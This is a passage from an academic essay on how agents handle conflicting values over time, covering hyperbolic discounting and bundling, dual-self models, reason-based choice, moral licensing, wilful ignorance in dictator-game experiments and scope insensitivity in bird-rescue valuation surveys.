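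Many economists use a simpler formula from David Laibson, which cuts the value of every reward that isn't immediate by an extra fixed factor. Preferences then reverse only when the sooner reward is imminent, perhaps because it arouses appetite or emotion. Ainslie objects that people who prefer 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years often don't prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 dollars in six, even though money a year away is too distant to arouse appetite. He adds that people put off dull tasks, which involves no particular arousal.

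### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie models a person as a series of selves, one for each moment, which share some goals and disagree about others. All the woman's selves want her to be someone who gives regularly, but on the evening out, the current self would rather the others did the giving. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. Later selves can't punish an earlier one, but tonight's choice is her best evidence about what she will do next month. This gives the current self a reason to cooperate, because if she goes out now, she can no longer expect the later gifts either.

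She is then choosing between a series of evenings and a series of gifts. With the same numbers as before, the totals on the first evening are as follows.

| Evenings decided together | Present value of going out each time | Present value of giving each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

She gives once she treats tonight's choice as settling four occasions. Bundling works because a hyperbolic discount curve is steep at short delays and flat at long ones, so going out has a large advantage only tonight. With exponential discounting, the total values of going out and of giving would grow in the same proportion, and she would go out however many occasions she bundled.

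The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this on students. More students chose larger, later payments when they made five choices at once than when they made them one at a time, several days apart. Telling students that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones had the same effect, but a weaker one. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar pattern in rats, which can't have been following a social norm about patience. The rats chose the larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice covered three trials.

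These results support bundling more clearly than they support hyperbolic curves. Bundling also works under Laibson's formula if the person discounts little apart from the extra factor. If that factor is one half and there is no other discounting, going out once beats giving once by 60 to 50, but giving twice beats going out twice by 100 to 90. Ainslie accepts this, but replies that the formula assumes the patience it ought to explain, since people and animals start out with steep discounting.

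A thought experiment by Monterosso supports the idea that a choice matters as a precedent. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Refusing makes sense to her only while her future smoking is uncertain.

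### Paying to remove a temptation

In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (2011), Fudenberg and Levine build on their 2006 dual-self model, which has one long-run self and a succession of short-run selves that each care only about the next day or so. The long-run self wants the short-run selves to do as well as possible in total, but restraining one of them has a self-control cost. This cost depends on the gap between the satisfaction that tempts the short-run self and the satisfaction the long-run self allows it.

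In a simplified version of the woman's choice, tonight's self gets 60 from the evening and nothing from the gift, while a later self gets 100 from the gift. If the effort of self-control subtracts half of that 60-point difference, giving is worth 100 − 30 = 70, so she gives. She would still give up as much as 30 for a standing order that made the gift automatically, because it would spare her the struggle.

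Fudenberg and Levine think the cost of resisting rises faster than the gap. Suppose the cost is the gap squared, divided by 60. Resisting then costs 60, which leaves giving worth only 40 against 60 for going out, so she goes out. She would pay up to 40 for the standing order. But if the evening and the gift each have only a one in ten chance of happening, the gap shrinks to 6 and the cost to 0.6. Giving is then worth 9.4 against 6 for going out, so she gives. The model therefore predicts fewer reversals when rewards are unlikely. Fudenberg and Levine report that a 1995 experiment, which they had not known about when they wrote the earlier paper, found this.

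Ainslie's account predicts a different pattern of payment. Twenty days ahead, the gift is worth 25 to the woman and the evening 20, so if she expects to give in, she will pay up to 5 for the standing order. On the night, she would pay up to 10 to cancel it. But if she trusts her rule about giving every month, she has little reason to pay anything. The two accounts therefore differ most about people who reliably resist. On the dual-self model, these people may still pay a lot to avoid the effort of resisting.

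Ainslie cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining takes little effort, although they smoke on other days. Fudenberg and Levine's model, in which the cost of self-control depends on the size of the temptation, could explain this because it allows a mental budget to serve as a commitment. In their main example, a consumer decides at the bank how much "pocket cash" to take to a nightclub, and this can be whatever sum she feels entitled to spend. By the same reasoning, a smoker who doesn't feel entitled to a cigarette on the Sabbath would feel no temptation. The two accounts then agree about her behaviour, but why the mental budget holds remains in dispute. Ainslie argues that breaking it would ruin her expectations about her later choices, and he complains that economists' dual-self models offer no explanation.

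Both accounts can explain why an agent that expects to give in would commit itself in advance, so ordinary examples of commitment don't help to decide between them. For example, people buy tempting food in small packages at a higher price, and set themselves deadlines for term papers. Pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice of immediate food.

### When different reasons motivate the same agent

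In the models of time, the agent's preferences change as time passes. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013), they change with the reasons that motivate her. A motivating reason is a feature of an option that may affect whether she prefers it. In the paper's example, she might favour a health policy because it makes care available to everyone or because it is cheap for her. If one policy covers everyone but is expensive for her, and another is cheap but leaves some people out, her preference between them can change depending on which reason motivates her.

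| Reasons that motivate her | She prefers |
|---|---|
| Availability and cheapness | universal care |
| Availability only | universal care |
| Cheapness only | cheap care |
| Neither | no preference |

A single "weighing relation" accounts for all four rows. It ranks having both features first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. Dietrich and List prove that such a relation exists whenever an agent meets two conditions. She must be indifferent between options to which the same motivating reasons apply. And when a new reason comes to motivate her, her preference between any two options it doesn't apply to must stay the same. For example, coming to care about wine shouldn't change how she ranks two dinners without wine.

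This mechanism can produce either a temporary switch or a lasting change. She may think only about cheapness while she reads a bill, and availability may motivate her again an hour later. Dietrich and List describe a policy maker who knows that invading an oil-producing country would mean war but doesn't really understand what a war involves. If he comes to understand it, that reason may motivate him for the rest of his life. They call both the switch and the lasting change changes in preference, although the weighing relation, as a disposition, stays fixed.

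Dietrich and List add that some reasons may crowd out others, as self-interested reasons may crowd out charitable ones. If cheapness and availability never motivate the woman at the same time, she never weighs them against each other, and her preferences don't determine which ranks higher. She then has plural values, although each gives her a clear ranking while it motivates her.

Shifting reasons can also produce circular preferences, as majority voting did earlier. Dietrich and List imagine a Sports Beetle that isn't big, a Family Hybrid that isn't fast, and a Monster Hummer that isn't environmentally friendly. A buyer might think of speed and size when comparing the Beetle with the Hybrid, and choose the Beetle. He takes the Hybrid over the Hummer when he thinks of speed and the environment, and the Hummer over the Beetle when he thinks of size and the environment. His ranking is consistent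 for any fixed set of reasons, but he has a different set in mind for each comparison.

Dietrich and List's later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), separates two ways context can matter. It can change which features of the options motivate the agent, or it can supply a feature that motivates her, such as whether an option breaks a local norm. At the door, the collector may make the woman think of the people the charity helps. Or she may always care about not being rude, but keeping her money is rude only at the door. If an observer left her alone with a leaflet about the charity's work, she should still give in the first case but not in the second.

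### Choosing for a self with other values

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), asks whose values should guide a person's decision when she expects a lasting change in her own. He proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

Suppose the woman must choose between the bank and the relief agency, and considers only her present and later selves. Today she rates a career at the bank 3 and one at the agency 8. She expects to adopt bankers' values if she works at the bank, and to rate the bank career 9 after some years there. If she works at the agency instead, she expects to rate the agency career 7 after some years. If her later self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, the bank scores 3(1 − w) + 9w and the agency scores 8(1 − w) + 7w. The bank scores higher when w is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

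The calculation puts both selves' ratings on one scale, which is as hard to justify as comparing the satisfactions of two different people. It can also favour whatever makes her easiest to please. If the bank flattered her so well that her later self would rate the career 20, a weight of 28 percent would be enough for the calculation to favour banking. Someone who now thinks she ought to help people may reasonably refuse to count the satisfaction of a self she would be ashamed to become.

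In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value before they can judge the result. One example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music, not just to get a good mark. She needs the class because she doesn't yet fully hear what is good about the music. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she grasps only in part. For a long time, such a student will listen to classical music one evening and watch television the next. One of her values is still forming, so she is neither switching between two settled values nor simply making mistakes.

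### Does the old choice come back?

A natural way to test whether an agent has switched between values or changed one is to put the agent back in the old context. If it makes its old choice again, it had only switched; otherwise, the value had changed.

The test gives a sensible result for the monthly evening out. The day after the woman spends the money, the next evening out is 29 days away and she again intends to give. The test also works for the music student if, three years after the class, she goes to concerts on free evenings when she would once have watched television.

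The test gives the wrong answer about a recovering alcoholic who returns to her old bar and orders water. Her old choice hasn't returned, so the test implies that she no longer values drinking. But on Ainslie's account, she may want the drink as much as ever and refuse it as a policy, because one drink would destroy her confidence in staying sober. Monterosso's angel suggests fixing the test by finding out what she would choose if this drink had no effect on later ones. That is hard to arrange because few recovering alcoholics would believe that a drink had no such effect.

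The test can also fail in the opposite direction. A convert to vegetarianism may still eat the roast at her parents' table, but now only to avoid hurting them. And when a choice doesn't return, a defender of fixed values can always say that the context wasn't the same. The observer therefore has to say in advance which features make up the context, as with any other redescription of an agent's options.

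### Does a good deed lead to a selfish one?

Going back to the door is also a poor test if the earlier gift affects what the woman does next. Psychologists have reported effects in both directions. One is moral licensing, in which people behave badly after a good deed, or give less, as Margolis's rule predicts. The other is moral consistency, in which one good deed makes another more likely. Ainslie's account fits both, because a person who has been good may relax her demands on herself, while repeated good conduct gives her a reputation with herself that she doesn't want to lose. Because the account fits either result, it is hard to refute with these data.

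The best-known licensing experiment, by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, found that people who had just rejected prejudiced statements were more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but a large replication across many laboratories found only 0.15. Two early meta-analyses put the average licensing effect at 0.31 and 0.32. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that both included only studies whose authors expected licensing, and that a later reanalysis found the true average might be zero.

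Ferguson and colleagues collected 217 effects from experiments with 31,242 participants, regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. They found a reliable licensing effect, of 0.25 standard deviations, only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating. At that size, someone who has just done a good deed will behave worse than someone who hasn't in about 57 percent of random pairings. They found a reliable consistency effect, of 0.44 standard deviations, only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which people agree to a small request to help and then face a larger one. So a small gift at the door should, if anything, make the woman more willing to agree when the charity asks for a larger one.

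In a second analysis, of 132 effects, people who had first behaved badly did more good afterwards, by 0.27 standard deviations. The account of latent preferences predicts this, since guilt keeps the losing value on the person's mind. Someone trying to repair her reputation would also do more good.

The latest preregistered replications are less favorable to licensing. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times the original size.

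| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent represents two of 25 findings, and one of those two was only marginally significant. Three of the five consistency results concerned charitable giving. If the true effects are as small as the replications suggest, a typical original study had about an 11 percent chance of detecting one, so many of the published successes were probably flukes or the result of selective reporting.

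One explanation for the failures is that nobody was watching the participants. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found a licensing effect of 0.65 when someone observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01. Experiments with observers may differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that being watched causes licensing. But it suggests that people relax after a good deed more because others have seen it than because they privately keep track of their own virtue. That is evidence against Margolis's rule as a description of most people, since his Smith keeps count whether or not anyone is watching.

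All these experiments compare groups, so they share a weakness with the supermarket study. If a good deed made half the participants more selfish and the other half more generous, the average would show no effect. Donnelly and colleagues recommend following the same person through several choices, which would reveal such a split. A study that used this design to test whether the woman's old choice came back would be better if it let her choose in private, where her earlier gift seems least likely to license a refusal, and if it didn't start with a small request.

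## Avoiding the conflict through ignorance and convenient errors

An agent can also avoid a conflict between its values by never finding out that there is one. If the woman leaves the charity's letter unopened, she doesn't learn how much good her 20 dollars would do this month, and she can spend the money on herself without refusing anybody. Economists use the term "wilful ignorance" for declining free information about how one's choice affects others. Experiments suggest that some people avoid the information because it would be awkward to have, though some of this ignorance is probably carelessness.

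### One free click

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the standard test, in which students played a dictator game with two options. Option A pays the dictator 6 dollars and option B pays 5. The recipient's payoff depends on which of two tables applies.

| Option | Conflict table (dictator, recipient) | No-conflict table (dictator, recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
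| B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

In the baseline, every dictator saw the conflict table, and 74 percent took B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient got four more. In the hidden-information treatment, the dictators knew that the two tables were equally likely and saw their own payoffs, but they had to click a button to see the recipient's. Clicking was free, yet 44 percent chose without doing so. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 86 percent of these took A. Among the dictators in this treatment who faced the conflict table, only 37 percent took B.

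These percentages come from very few people. In the baseline, 14 of 19 dictators took B. The other treatment had 32 dictators, but only 16 faced the conflict table, and six of those took B. If hiding the payoffs had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 4 percent of the time.

A stable concern for who gets what can't explain the drop. Suppose a dictator's utility is her own payoff plus w times the recipient's. When she sees the conflict table, A is worth 6 + w and B is worth 5 + 5w, so she takes B if w is above 1/4. When the payoffs are hidden, taking A blind is worth 6 + 3w on average. If she clicks to reveal them, then takes B under the conflict table and A under the other, she gets 5.5 + 5w on average. That beats taking A blind when w is above 1/4, so everyone who would take B in the baseline should click. People with a lower w take A whatever they learn, so they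 have no use for the information. Hiding the payoffs should therefore not change the share of fair choices. Konow (2022) writes in *Virtue Preferences* that neither selfish nor moral people should avoid information.

Ignorance alone is therefore weak evidence that dictators were avoiding a conflict. About a quarter of the dictators in the baseline took A, and people like them could skip the click without having any conflict to avoid. The fall in fair choices is stronger evidence.

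### A robust effect of uncertain size

A click takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. To remove these differences between finding out and staying ignorant, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two paper folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that didn't. Dictators had to open one, so both options took the same effort. They then took an envelope of cash, kept their share and dropped the rest in a box, so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Fifty-three percent still chose ignorance. Under the conflict table, 78 percent chose fairly when everyone knew the payoffs and 22 percent when they could avoid knowing. The experiment was even smaller than the original, with 54 students including the recipients. Those percentages are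 consistent with seven of nine dictators choosing fairly in the first case and two of nine in the second.

Larger samples confirm the effect but suggest it is smaller than in the original experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they were given it. The drop in the original experiment was 37 points.

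*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used this game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45 percent) stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies. Some of the variation makes sense, since people avoid information less when fairness costs them less, and more when they are short of time. Other causes look trivial. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. In a later experiment, reported in *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025), about 70 percent stayed ignorant when the button shared a screen with options A and B, compared with about 30 percent when it had its own screen. Yet two versions of the 2014 game that differed in much the same way produced nearly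 identical rates.

Some studies found no effect. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norway, donation decisions and trust games. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* adds one from a bribery game. It suggests that taking the largest bribe may not break a strong norm in some settings, so people would have less need for an excuse.

Such swings make an ignorance rate an unreliable measure of how selfish people are. Moving a button to another screen is very unlikely to change how much someone cares about strangers, but it may change how easily that person can act without thinking of them.

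### What ignorance protects

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people choose fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. In *First Show Me the Money*, Moradi and Nesterov (2017) model this by subtracting a fixed amount from the dictator's utility whenever she knowingly takes the selfish option over the fair one. If that amount is 0.5, three dictators with different weights on the recipient's payoff behave as follows.

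| Weight on the recipient (w) | When she sees the conflict table | When the payoffs are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | takes A | doesn't click, takes A |
| 0.2 | takes B | doesn't click, takes A |
| 0.3 | takes B | clicks, takes B if there is a conflict |

Only the middle dictator changes her behaviour. When she can see the conflict table, A is worth 6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 5.7 to her and B is worth 6, so she chooses B. When the payoffs are hidden, A is worth 6.6 and clicking to reveal them is worth 6.5, so she chooses A without clicking. Her utility function is the same in both cases, but it depends on what she knows as well as what people receive.

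The model doesn't specify whose opinion the dictator fears, but it seems to be her own. The recipient never learns whether she clicked, so a dictator who cared only about how she looked to others could click in secret, take A, and leave the recipient with the same impression as if she had chosen blind. Larson and Capra's envelopes also rule out the experimenters as the audience. Other people's blame can also matter when they know about the ignorance, since Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber found in an experiment that ignorance partly shields people from blame.

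Grossman and Joël van der Weele developed the idea of a private audience in a 2017 model of self-signalling. A person in their model isn't sure how generous she is, and infers it from her own actions much as a stranger would. If she knowingly takes A, she learns something unwelcome about herself, but if she takes it blind, she can still believe that she would have been fair had she known. She can also infer something from not clicking, though, since she could have clicked. The excuse should therefore get weaker as the ignorance becomes more obviously deliberate, as it did when Grossman made people choose actively. A model with a fixed cost of 0.5 wouldn't predict that. Neither model would predict that half of Larson and Capra's dictators would open a folder labelled as the one that kept them ignorant.

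In *Rationalization* (2013), the economists Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni propose that people choose only options they can justify. Their agent has one preference and a set of rationales, each of which compares the options in its own way. An option is justifiable if at least one rationale puts it above every other option on the menu, and the agent chooses the justifiable option she likes best.

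Suppose a dictator simply prefers more money, and her rationales are equality and the greatest total payoff. Under the conflict table, both rationales favour B, which splits the money equally and pays out 10 dollars in total, compared with 7 for A, so she takes B. When the payoffs are hidden, the recipient can expect 3 dollars from either option, and A gives the dictator a dollar more. The total-payoff rationale now supports A, so she takes A. She has a reason not to click to reveal the payoffs, because doing so might remove this justification.

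Under self-signalling, awkward knowledge makes the selfish option, A, less attractive, but a large enough payment should outweigh that. If A paid 6.50 dollars, the middle dictator in the table would take it even when she could see the conflict, since it would be worth 6.2 to her against 6 for B. A rationaliser with no rationale for A would still take B. Raising the payment for A while showing all the payoffs could therefore distinguish self-signalling from rationalisation, unless the larger sum itself suggested a new rationale.

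The rationalisation model can also be tested against choices from different menus, though it rules out few records of choice. If every rationale is a complete ranking, the model fits 18 of the 24 possible records over three options. In the other six, someone picks an option, x, from the full menu but picks each of the other two over x in pairs. If she can justify x on the full menu, she can also justify it in each pair, so she must prefer the other two. Neither of them can then be justifiable on the full menu, which means that every rationale ranks x first. But then she couldn't have justified choosing either of them over x in a pair. The model rules out much more if an analyst specifies the preference and the rationales beforehand, as with the values in a vote.

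### Paying to leave

People in laboratory experiments do something similar to crossing the street to avoid a collector. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave participants 10 dollars to divide with a recipient who didn't yet know about the game. They then let participants leave with 9 dollars instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the money. Over two studies, about a third of the participants left.

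Concern about money, whoever gets it, can't explain why dictators paid to leave. A selfish dictator could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars, and a slightly generous one could have kept 9 and given 1. Warm glow can't explain it either, because someone who leaves gives nothing. Almost nobody paid to leave a private version of the game, in which the recipient would never learn where any gift had come from. So the dictators seem to have left because of what the recipient would expect or think. Someone worried only about what her actions revealed about her own character would have had just as much reason to leave the private game.

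This evidence suggests that people care what others think of them, whereas the secret click suggests that dictators care what they think of themselves. The two experiments don't contradict each other, since people can care about both, but neither motive alone can explain both results.

Spiekermann describes an experiment that supports the idea that some people try to influence what the recipient believes. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 people play a dictator game through the website of *Die Welt*, with either 1,000 or 3,000 euros to divide. Of the dictators with 3,000 euros, 2.6 percent gave exactly 500 when the recipient would find out which sum they had, and 7.6 percent did when the recipient wouldn't. A gift of 500 euros looks fair to a recipient who doesn't know about the larger sum, because it is half of 1,000. The effect is real but small, and the great majority of dictators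 with 3,000 euros didn't give exactly 500 in either case.

### Risk and arithmetic as excuses

People can also know all the relevant facts and still weigh them conveniently. Charities sometimes waste money, so a donor who gives less when success is uncertain may simply dislike risk. Christine Exley (2016) separated this motive from excuse-making. She first found the donation that each participant valued as much as 10 dollars for themselves. Then she offered lotteries with a 5 to 95 percent chance of paying out, some for the participant and some for the charity, and measured the guaranteed amount that participants valued as much as each lottery.

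Suppose the woman values 20 dollars for the charity as much as 10 for herself, and trades smaller sums at the same rate. She also values a 50 percent chance of 20 dollars for the charity as much as a certain 10 for the charity. She should then value that chance as much as 5 dollars for herself. If she takes 4 dollars for herself instead, she is treating the risk as worse than she did when both options benefited the charity.

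Exley found that when the lottery and the certain amount went to the same party, participants responded to the charity's risk much as they did to their own. When they had to choose between their own money and the charity's, they became more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own. Both changes favour the participant, and an ordinary dislike of risk can't produce both. But the comparison depends on the first step. If that step overstated people's generosity, so that the woman really needed a donation of 25 dollars to match 10 for herself, her later choices would look like excuses when they only reflected her usual rate of exchange between the charity's money and her own.

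Exley and Judd Kessler extended the idea to plain mistakes in *Motivated Errors* (2024), which Grossman and Hua single out for covering a broad variety of confusing decisions. Participants who had a selfish reason to err made mistakes that psychologists usually attribute to limited ability. These mistakes disappeared or became much rarer when the selfish reason was absent. In an invented example, the woman can take 1.20 dollars or let a charity have 35 + 35 + 35 + 35 cents. She takes the money, as if the charity's coins came to about a dollar. If she adds the same coins correctly when the 1.20 would go to another charity, poor arithmetic can't explain her mistake. A general lack of interest can't explain it either, since people should pay more attention when their own money is at stake.

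Convenient errors can reach as far as the idea of fairness. Spiekermann reports an experiment from 2000 in which James Konow had pairs of students stuff ten envelopes each. He credited one of them with more money per envelope, for no reason connected with their work, and let that student divide the total. These dictators kept 59 percent on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers in exactly the same positions, with nothing at stake for themselves. On average they gave more to the stranger with the higher credit. Students who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some of the dictators had apparently talked themselves into a principle that justified what they had just done, and they went on applying it when it no longer paid. (Spiekermann allows that they may instead have identified with the stranger in their old position.)

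### Inattention and the wish not to choose

Some people who don't click to reveal the payoffs may be inattentive, and in this game they look the same as people who avoid the information on purpose. When the payoffs are hidden, A is the better choice for nearly everyone. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) therefore reject the argument that, because ignorant people choose selfishly, their ignorance must come from selfishness.

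Vu and colleagues also had a better test. According to Big Think, they compared people who chose to inform themselves with people who were given the information regardless. If participants missed the button at random, the two groups should be equally generous, but the people who informed themselves were more generous by about 7 percentage points. That counts against pure inattention. But it doesn't show that anyone was looking for an excuse, because thoroughly selfish people have no use for the information, and without them the group that clicks will be more generous.

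Grossman and Hua report that participants readily click to reveal information hidden by default when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. This is the clearest evidence against inattention as the only explanation for why people stay ignorant.

tho Pesch and colleagues tried to measure how much each motive contributes. They recruited 878 people online and had them make several decisions over about ten days, once with all payoffs in view and once with some hidden behind a free click. In one decision, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient division between two charities. In a third, also about two charities, one option was simply better, so there was nothing to trade off.

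| Decision | Left the payoffs hidden | Shift in choices when payoffs could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Self against charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Fairness against efficiency, two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| No trade-off, two charities | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

The avoidance in the middle row is hard to explain as an excuse for selfishness, because participants had no money of their own at stake. They avoided the information almost as often as in the first decision, and it changed their choices just as much. Some of them may have wanted to avoid weighing fairness against efficiency. A person with plural values has good reason to want this, since looking would give her a choice that her values don't settle. Those who stayed ignorant only in this decision were more prosocial than those who did so only when their own money was involved, which fits the idea that two moral concerns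 were in conflict.

Tho Pesch and colleagues sorted the cases of ignorance in the first decision by where else the same people stayed ignorant. People who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake accounted for 41 percent of the cases, those who also did so in the fairness decision but not in the easy one for 19 percent, and those who did so in every decision for 33 percent. Only about half of the first group took the fair option when they could see everything and the selfish one when they could avoid looking. If only these people count as using ignorance as an excuse, excuses explain about 21 percent of the ignorance.

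The figures are approximate, and the share for inattention could well be too low. The easy decision with hidden payoffs always came in the last wave, and participants ignored information less as the waves went on. Inattentive people were also more likely to be missing from the data, because participants who dropped out scored lower on conscientiousness. Exley and Kessler had likewise found in 2023 that concern for one's image drives some avoidance of information, but less than the literature had suggested.

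### Ignorance that keeps people generous

Not everyone who avoids information does so to keep more money. Moradi and Nesterov ran a version of the game in Berlin in which dictators saw what the recipient would get but had to click to see their own payoffs. Around three in ten didn't click, and over 80 percent of these took the option that was better for the recipient. (The paper is a preliminary draft, and gives 34 percent in its summary and 28 percent in its introduction.)

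These people may not have trusted themselves. If the woman knows that seeing an extra dollar would tempt her, she can stay generous by not looking, as a dieter might avoid the dessert menu. But many of them may have had no temptation to avoid. Anyone with w above 1/4 takes the generous option whether or not it costs her a dollar, so the information wouldn't change her choice, just as the recipient's payoff wouldn't change a selfish dictator's. To show that ignorance protects generosity, an experiment has to find people who stay generous when they can avoid looking and turn selfish when they can't. Grossman and Hua accept that some people use ignorance as a commitment, but describe this as rare and easily disrupted by small changes in the framing or the incentives.

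Moradi and Nesterov also changed the usual order of events. When dictators saw their own payoffs first, 58 percent made the selfish choice. When they saw their own payoffs only after deciding whether to look at the recipient's, 25 or 33 percent did (the draft gives both figures). Moradi and Nesterov argue that concern for one's image can't explain this, because ignorance is an equally good excuse in either order, and that seeing one's own money first puts people in a selfish frame of mind. They may be right, but the new order also put the decision about looking on an earlier screen than the choice between A and B. In Grossman and Hua's experiment, separating the screens had a large effect even though what people saw first stayed the same.

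### Is the preference for fairness an illusion?

Dana and colleagues' subtitle calls the preference for fairness "illusory", which is close to the truth for some participants. They pay for a fair outcome when they can see that they are paying for it, but they won't make a free click to bring it about. Even so, their behaviour doesn't show that they have no concern for the recipient. The dictator with a weight of 0.2 does care about the recipient, though less than the baseline suggests. If B brought the recipient 6 dollars more than A, she would give up her dollar for it even if she gave no thought to how she looked.

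The word also doesn't describe most people. In tho Pesch and colleagues' study, 61 percent chose generously both when they saw the payoffs and when they could have avoided them, and 19 percent chose selfishly both times. Another 17 percent switched from generous to selfish when they could avoid looking, but about a quarter of those looked at the payoffs and still chose selfishly. Since 3 percent switched the other way, some of the switching was probably wavering. The people who switched scored between the two consistent groups on a standard measure of prosociality, as the middle row of the model predicts.

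Spiekermann and Arne Weiss have suggested a kinder reading, in which some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A dictator who thinks this way has a real but conditional preference for fairness, rather than an illusory one. But she could remove the uncertainty with a free click, and Spiekermann himself holds that people ought to find out when doing so is easy and leads to better outcomes.

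There is also some evidence that people adopt such conditions when it suits them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player could propose an equal split of 10 dollars, a split of 8 to 2 in the proposer's favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss seemed fair to 81 percent of proposers but only 51 percent of receivers. The proposers guessed that 76 percent of receivers would call it fair. Hua, however, found little sign of the same self-serving bias in beliefs about how many people leave the payoffs hidden. Participants who knew they would soon face the choice themselves didn't convince themselves that ignorance was more common.

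In Konow's own theory, a person puts less weight on moral concerns as the consequences of her choice seem more remote. If hiding the recipient's payoffs lowers the woman's weight from 0.3 to 0.2, she no longer has a reason to click, so she needs no excuse for not clicking and isn't hiding anything from herself. Her preferences have changed with the setting, as Dietrich and List describe, and both weights are equally hers.

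Whether her ignorance is a bias depends on which of her choices she would stand by. If on reflection she puts a weight of 0.3 on the recipient, she should have clicked, and by not clicking she lost 0.1 by her own reckoning. If her considered weight is 0.2, and she regards her discomfort at knowing as a weakness rather than something she values, then the blind choice was right for her and her mistake was choosing generously when she could see the payoffs.

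## Giving that ignores how much good it does

Convenient errors save people money, but donors also seem to make errors that gain them nothing. They may pay as much to prevent a small harm as a large one, give more to one named child than to many nameless ones, or split their money into small gifts to charities that differ greatly in merit. Psychologists and economists usually call all three biases. They would be biases in a donor whose only altruistic value was the good her money does, but a second value, such as loyalty to a cause, could also produce them.

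### Twenty-five dollars for any number of birds

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists can put a price on such harm by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, and Exxon funded research on how accurate the answers are. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. They told the shoppers that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route far from Georgia, and gave different shoppers different figures for the number of birds. The shoppers also learned that a new rule would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. The researchers then asked them the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for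 the covers.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 |

Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the answers to rise with the number of birds. The 8-dollar gap between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about 29 dollars, so the results are consistent with a moderate rise but not with anything close to a hundredfold one.

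Diminishing returns don't explain the result. The flyway had 8.5 million birds, so the last of 200,000 birds saved would matter almost as much as the first. If a household's utility rose with the logarithm of the bird population, saving 200,000 birds would still be worth about 99 times as much as saving 2,000. A household that would pay 25 dollars to save the larger number should therefore offer about 25 cents to save the smaller. A tight budget doesn't explain the result either, because a household that can afford 25 dollars can also afford 25 cents.

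That calculation assumes that the household cares only about the number of birds. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that such tests treat preventing a bird's death in oil as no better than adding a bird to the population by other means. Someone who objects to companies leaving oil where birds will land in it may care mainly that they stop. All three groups of shoppers read about the same rule and the same covers, so this person could reasonably have given the same answer whatever the number of birds.

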